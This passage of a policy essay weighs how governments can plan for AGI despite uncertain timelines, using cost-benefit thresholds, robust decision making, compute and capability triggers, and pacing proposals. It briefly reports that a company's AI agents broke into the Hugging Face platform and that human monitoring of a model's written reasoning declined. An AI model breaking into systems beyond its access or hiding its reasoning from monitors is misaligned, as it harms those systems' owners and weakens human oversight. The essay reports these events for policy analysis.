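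A large expected loss justifies a measure only if the measure prevents more of that loss than it costs. Suppose a government thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and that being unprepared would then cost £500 billion. Its expected loss is £50 billion. If a testing centre costs £1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the harm, it saves £5 billion on average and is worth building. If spending a second £1 billion would prevent only another 1% of the harm, it saves £500 million on average, which is less than it costs.

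Without that step, the argument justifies almost anything. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs any downside. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a very small chance of eternal hell is worth avoiding.

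The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent every other imaginable cause of extinction, including an alien invasion, so it can't help a government decide what to do first. It would also rule out the AI restrictions it is supposed to support if there is even a tiny chance that they would make extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

Setting a limit on the argument makes it clearer how accurate a forecast needs to be. In the example, the testing centre is worth building if AGI has more than a 2% chance of arriving within five years. The second £1 billion is worth spending only if the chance is above 20%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so the case for the testing centre is strong even if their estimate was far too high.

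Forecasters disagree about whether the chance is above 20%. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI within thirteen years, while the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecasts are therefore good enough for the first decision but not the second.

### Do small changes in the date matter?

Raising the chance of AGI within five years from 10% to 12% wouldn't change either decision. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They think the large shift towards earlier dates in informed estimates since 2020 matters more. *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a discussion whose participants disagreed widely about the date, but several of them took this shift as a reason to start planning.

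This is right about whether to start preparing, but three years can determine whether a new regulator opens before or after AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues concede elsewhere that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

Whether a pause in AI development is a good plan depends on timelines, although some campaigners for a pause say a good plan shouldn't. If AGI is three years away, a pause might prevent an imminent disaster. If it is fifty years away, a pause now would delay useful products for a long time and might lose public support before it was needed.

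But a law that had to change with every small forecast revision would be out of date before the British Parliament passed it. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by more than a year between January and April 2026. Britain's governing party had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and by that January the government still hadn't introduced them.

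## Which decisions can be made without knowing the date?

A government can decide without knowing the date if every credible forecast leads to the same choice, or if it can tie the choice to something it will observe. Hiring people who can test AI systems makes sense on almost any timeline. A government can hold off on requiring stricter security until a model needs it, as long as somebody is checking whether models do. The date matters most for expensive measures that have to start early.

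### When a forecast error changes the decision

Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a loss of A if AGI arrives within the planning period. If the probability of arrival is p, the measure saves pA on average, so it pays when

p > C / A

In the earlier example, the threshold was 2% for the testing centre (£1 billion to avert £50 billion of harm) and 20% for a second £1 billion (to avert another £5 billion). The table shows the average gain, after costs, for forecasters who give AGI a 5% to 50% chance of arriving within five years.

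| Chance of AGI within five years | Gain from the first £1 billion | Gain from the second £1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1.5 billion | −£0.75 billion |
| 10% | £4 billion | −£0.5 billion |
| 20% | £9 billion | £0 |
| 35% | £16.5 billion | £0.75 billion |
| 50% | £24 billion | £1.5 billion |

All five forecasters should want the centre, even though the highest forecast is ten times the lowest. Better forecasts wouldn't help with this decision because they wouldn't change it.

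Knowing which forecast is right would help an official decide whether to spend the second £1 billion. Suppose she finds the five forecasts equally credible. Their average is 24%, so she spends the money and gains £200 million on average. If she could first find out which forecast was right, she would spend it only if that forecast was 35% or 50%, and her average gain would be £450 million. The information is therefore worth £250 million to her.

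The formula leaves out the option to wait. Suppose the chance of AGI is spread evenly over the five years and the measure works as soon as she pays for it. If she would know after a year which forecaster was right, waiting before spending the second £1 billion would gain about £310 million on average, which is better than acting now. If she would learn nothing in that year, waiting would gain only about £10 million. Waiting to spend the first £1 billion would lose her more than £2 billion, even if she then knew for certain which forecaster was right.

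The formula also treats A as a known number, although much of it is a value judgement. Two ministers could both accept a 10% forecast, yet one could put the avertable loss at £5 billion and the other at £50 billion because they disagree about how to weigh deaths or lost freedom against money. The first should then reject the measure and the second should accept it. The dispute over whether it is worse to act too early or too late is largely about A and the hidden parts of C, so a more accurate forecast of the date wouldn't settle it.

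Nor does the formula show who pays, although AI as Normal Technology treats unevenly spread costs as a reason to demand a better justification.

### Measures that take years to build

Suppose a new regulator takes four years to set up and AGI might arrive at the end of 2031. To be ready by then, the government has to start by the end of 2027. If clear evidence appears only two years before AGI, a government that waits for it will open the regulator at the end of 2033, two years late. When a measure takes longer to put in place than the time between clear evidence and AGI, the government has to act on a forecast or accept that it may be late.

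Very short timelines weaken the case for slow measures, because a regulator that opens in four years can't help with AGI that arrives in two. The probability in the formula should therefore cover only the period when the measure would be working. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, split evenly at 2% a year, a testing centre that took four years to build would be working only in the fifth. The relevant chance would be 2%, and the centre would only break even over a five-year plan. Over ten years, with the same 2% in each year, the relevant chance would be 12%, and the centre would be well worth building.

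Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive in 2027 should prefer measures that work within months, such as emergency plans or agreements with the leading companies.

Lawmakers sometimes introduce a bill quickly, but passing it and putting it into effect take longer. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, turned the central part of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill within seven weeks. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Both chambers still have to pass it, and then an agency has to hire staff and write the detailed rules.

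### Which policies depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are useful on any timeline from strategies that make sense only on some. They also suggest different signals for different areas of policy. To test their grouping, the last column of the table lists what the date would still change.

| Measure | When to act, according to Sarma and colleagues | What the date would still change |
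|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, testing capacity, tracking of AI progress | Now | How much to spend |
| Security rules for dangerous abilities | When a system shows the ability | How soon testers must be in place |
| Research funding, training, computing infrastructure | Continuously | Which projects will pay off in time |
| Support for displaced workers | When effects appear in jobs, wages or productivity | When to start building the system |
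| Aggressive near-term safety requirements | If timelines are short | Whether to do it at all |
| Waiting to see before adjusting workforce policy | If timelines are long | Whether to do it at all |

The grouping works best for testing capacity and technical staff, which governments need to apply most of the other policies, because someone has to notice when a model becomes dangerous. But the second £1 billion in the example shows that whether a policy is right on every timeline can depend on its size.

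Security rules have to cover dangerous models that haven't been released, so officials need early access to them. They also need to judge whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Officials can wait for the ability to appear before setting rules, but they need testers in place beforehand. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for those testers on the shorter of the plausible timelines.

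Their case for ignoring timelines in research and training is weaker. They argue that programmes take years to mature and that stopping and starting them is costly, which is a good reason not to react to every revised forecast. But a ten-year plan to train more programmers looks much less attractive if AI will do most programming in three years. Support for AI research may also bring forward the dangers that the security policies are meant to handle.

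Support for workers is easier to separate into parts. A government could pass the law and build the payment system now, but start payments only when employment falls by a stated amount. Total employment would be a better measure than jobs lost to AI, because employers and workers often won't know whether AI caused a job loss. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI takes over many kinds of office work at once, retraining may fail because there are no comparable jobs to train for. In that case, a scheme that can only pay for courses would be the wrong one, even if it started early.

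### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on a forecast. Planners usually agree on a prediction first and then look for the best plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes starting with a proposed plan instead. Analysts test the plan in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions to find the conditions that make it fail, then change it so that it fails in fewer of them.

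One example is a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 it planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND researchers tested the plan in 200 possible futures. They counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% higher than the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the futures.

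The plan became too expensive only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

The researchers then kept the same early steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between supply and demand exceeded a set size, the agency would take further action. Adding the checks cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and water storage early, which cut them to 25. Local people who doubted climate change supported it too.

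Lempert and colleagues also studied whether federal terrorism insurance would save American taxpayers money. Of 17 uncertain factors, two mattered most: the chance of a very large attack, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The insurance saved money over a wide range of assumptions about both. Two government agencies had reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. As in the smaller C/A calculation, the analyst asks what someone would have to believe to reject the policy, and then whether that belief is reasonable.

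A simple comparison for AI might look like the table below, which uses invented figures. The middle columns give each plan's total cost in billions of pounds, including harm from AI and the cost of the policy. A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2036 | No AGI before 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
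| Wait for clear evidence | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Build testing capacity, and tighten rules when tests show danger | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Impose strict limits now | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Building testing capacity has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best plan in only one of the three futures. This result doesn't require agreement on how likely each future is. But if tightening rules after a warning came too late to help much in 2029, and the cost in that case was more than £90 billion, strict limits would have the smallest maximum regret. So the choice depends heavily on how much a government can still do once the danger becomes visible.

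A plan that fails in 30 of 200 futures doesn't necessarily have a 15% chance of failure, because nobody knows how likely each future is. Somebody also has to decide which futures to include, and one far-fetched disaster could determine the result. The water researchers had a reasonable model of how rain becomes drinking water, but nobody has a comparable model of how AGI would affect a country. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. For AI, the method is probably most useful for finding the assumption that would make a plan fail.

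### Tying action to an observation

The water agency's five-yearly check is an example of a trigger, which is an observation chosen in advance to start a response or a review. A usable trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, someone to take the measurement and an agreed next step.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider plans based on long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both warning signs are sensible but not yet precise enough. The date of the first, for example, depends on how reliably AI must succeed. At the current pace, METR's 50% time horizon will reach two working weeks around March 2027. If AI had to succeed 99% of the time, the illustrative curve used earlier for time horizons would put the same milestone in mid-2029.

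The EU's AI Act has a more exact trigger. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then notify the Commission and meet extra safety and security duties. The Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities, and must update the thresholds when technology makes them outdated.

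Computing power is a convenient but rough trigger, because a company can count it before anyone tests the model. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a warning that many models probably now exceed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that less computing power can produce leading abilities. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as they did after Cotra's 2020 forecast, a company can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using a ninth of the computation. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

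The backup rule has a different problem, which is that companies can't easily tell in advance when they will face stricter duties. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. The same vagueness gives the Commission room to react to something unexpected.

In *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, Liccardo describes a proposed American safety standard that would rise automatically as the industry's practices improved. Under the bill, a federal centre would identify the best practices, and companies that matched them would get protection from some state lawsuits. The standard would not depend on a date or a fixed level of AI ability. But the industry's best practices may still be inadequate, and the standard would rise in response to better safety practices rather than more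 dangerous models.

### Do triggers produce a response?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI milestones trigger major policy changes. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore recommend using milestones to keep reassessing the situation, without committing to a response in advance.

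However, nobody had promised to do anything when AI passed the bar exam. The examples show that governments don't react automatically to impressive results, which is a reason to agree on the response beforehand. They also predate the events of mid-2026. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan decided to support her bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, she and Obernolte mention a new executive order that asks companies to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review.

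OpenAI's Astra model is a better test, because the company had set a threshold in advance. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some internal work to add safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

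OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned a broad release but kept the strongest hacking abilities for a limited group of testers. The model was out by 4 September, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

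So the threshold did lead to a response, though it delayed the work by only about a month. OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The threshold may not have been the only cause of the response, either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gives another reason for the new safeguards, an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

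### Imperfect tests

A trigger can also fail because the test is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag four dangerous models and between nine and ten safe ones, so most of its alarms will be false. If regulators give the flagged models a second, independent test with the same error rates, about 77% of those flagged by both tests will be dangerous.

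That favours a small, temporary response to a first alarm and a larger one after confirmation. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, pausing some work while it was unsure and deciding on the release after more tests. But a second test helps much less if it has the same flaw as the first, and because it is run only after an alarm, it won't find a dangerous model that the first test missed.

More capable models can also be harder to test. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra through its written reasoning. Most tests also soon become too easy for the best models, so somebody has to keep replacing the measurements that triggers use.

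Much of this work hasn't been done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed rules for the industry, finds that the proposal contains far more on overriding state laws than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who should carry out the assessments.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because risk assessment is still immature. He is probably right, but a written threshold still helps because an official who decides not to act then has to explain why.

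### When there is little time to react

The hardest problem is that harm may follow the trigger before anyone can respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way once it can do 160-hour tasks. The table shows the time horizon at which the trigger must be set to leave enough time to respond.

| Time needed to respond | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
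| 12 months | 49 hours | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 3 months | 119 hours | 90 hours | 50 hours |
| 1 month | 145 hours | 132 hours | 109 hours |

At the current pace, a government that needs a year to respond would have to set its trigger at 16 hours, which AI has already passed. If progress then doubled in speed, that trigger would have been ten times too high. A government that can respond in a month hardly needs to know the pace. It is therefore often better to write the rules and give an agency the power to use them in advance than to try to predict how fast AI will improve.

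The trigger could also slow progress down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal limits on AI that improves itself, while still calling a pause in development "infeasible and undesirable". A company that finished a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

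The rule would apply whether the stronger model arrived in 2027 or 2040. It would still need a test of what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", and a company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

Lifland estimates that the wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements. He calls the wait a good first step but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. His figures are rough because they come from the AI Futures Project's model, which recently failed a test badly. They still suggest that a wait of this length would give governments only a few more months to prepare.

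Anthropic has promised a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try a 14-day wait and that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is somewhat too low. Research continues during such a delay, which helps explain why the effect is so small.

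### Forecasts that still help

Governments that rely on triggers still need forecasts, though mostly of specific abilities rather than AGI. To set a trigger, they need to know how quickly the relevant ability is improving and how long a response will take. Testers can also use forecasts a few months ahead to decide what to prepare for. OpenAI's early warning about Astra gave the company more than three weeks to run further tests and strengthen its safeguards before it confirmed the rating.

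For slow measures, an official needs to know only whether the chance of AGI arriving while the measure is working is above or below C/A. That is easier to judge than when AGI will arrive, although probabilities close to C/A would still need care.

Forecasters could also estimate what a policy would change. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether her decision would affect it. Lifland's estimate of the waiting period's effect is useful because anyone considering a 90-day rule can weigh a few months of delay against the rule's drawbacks, even if they think his date for AGI is ten years too early.
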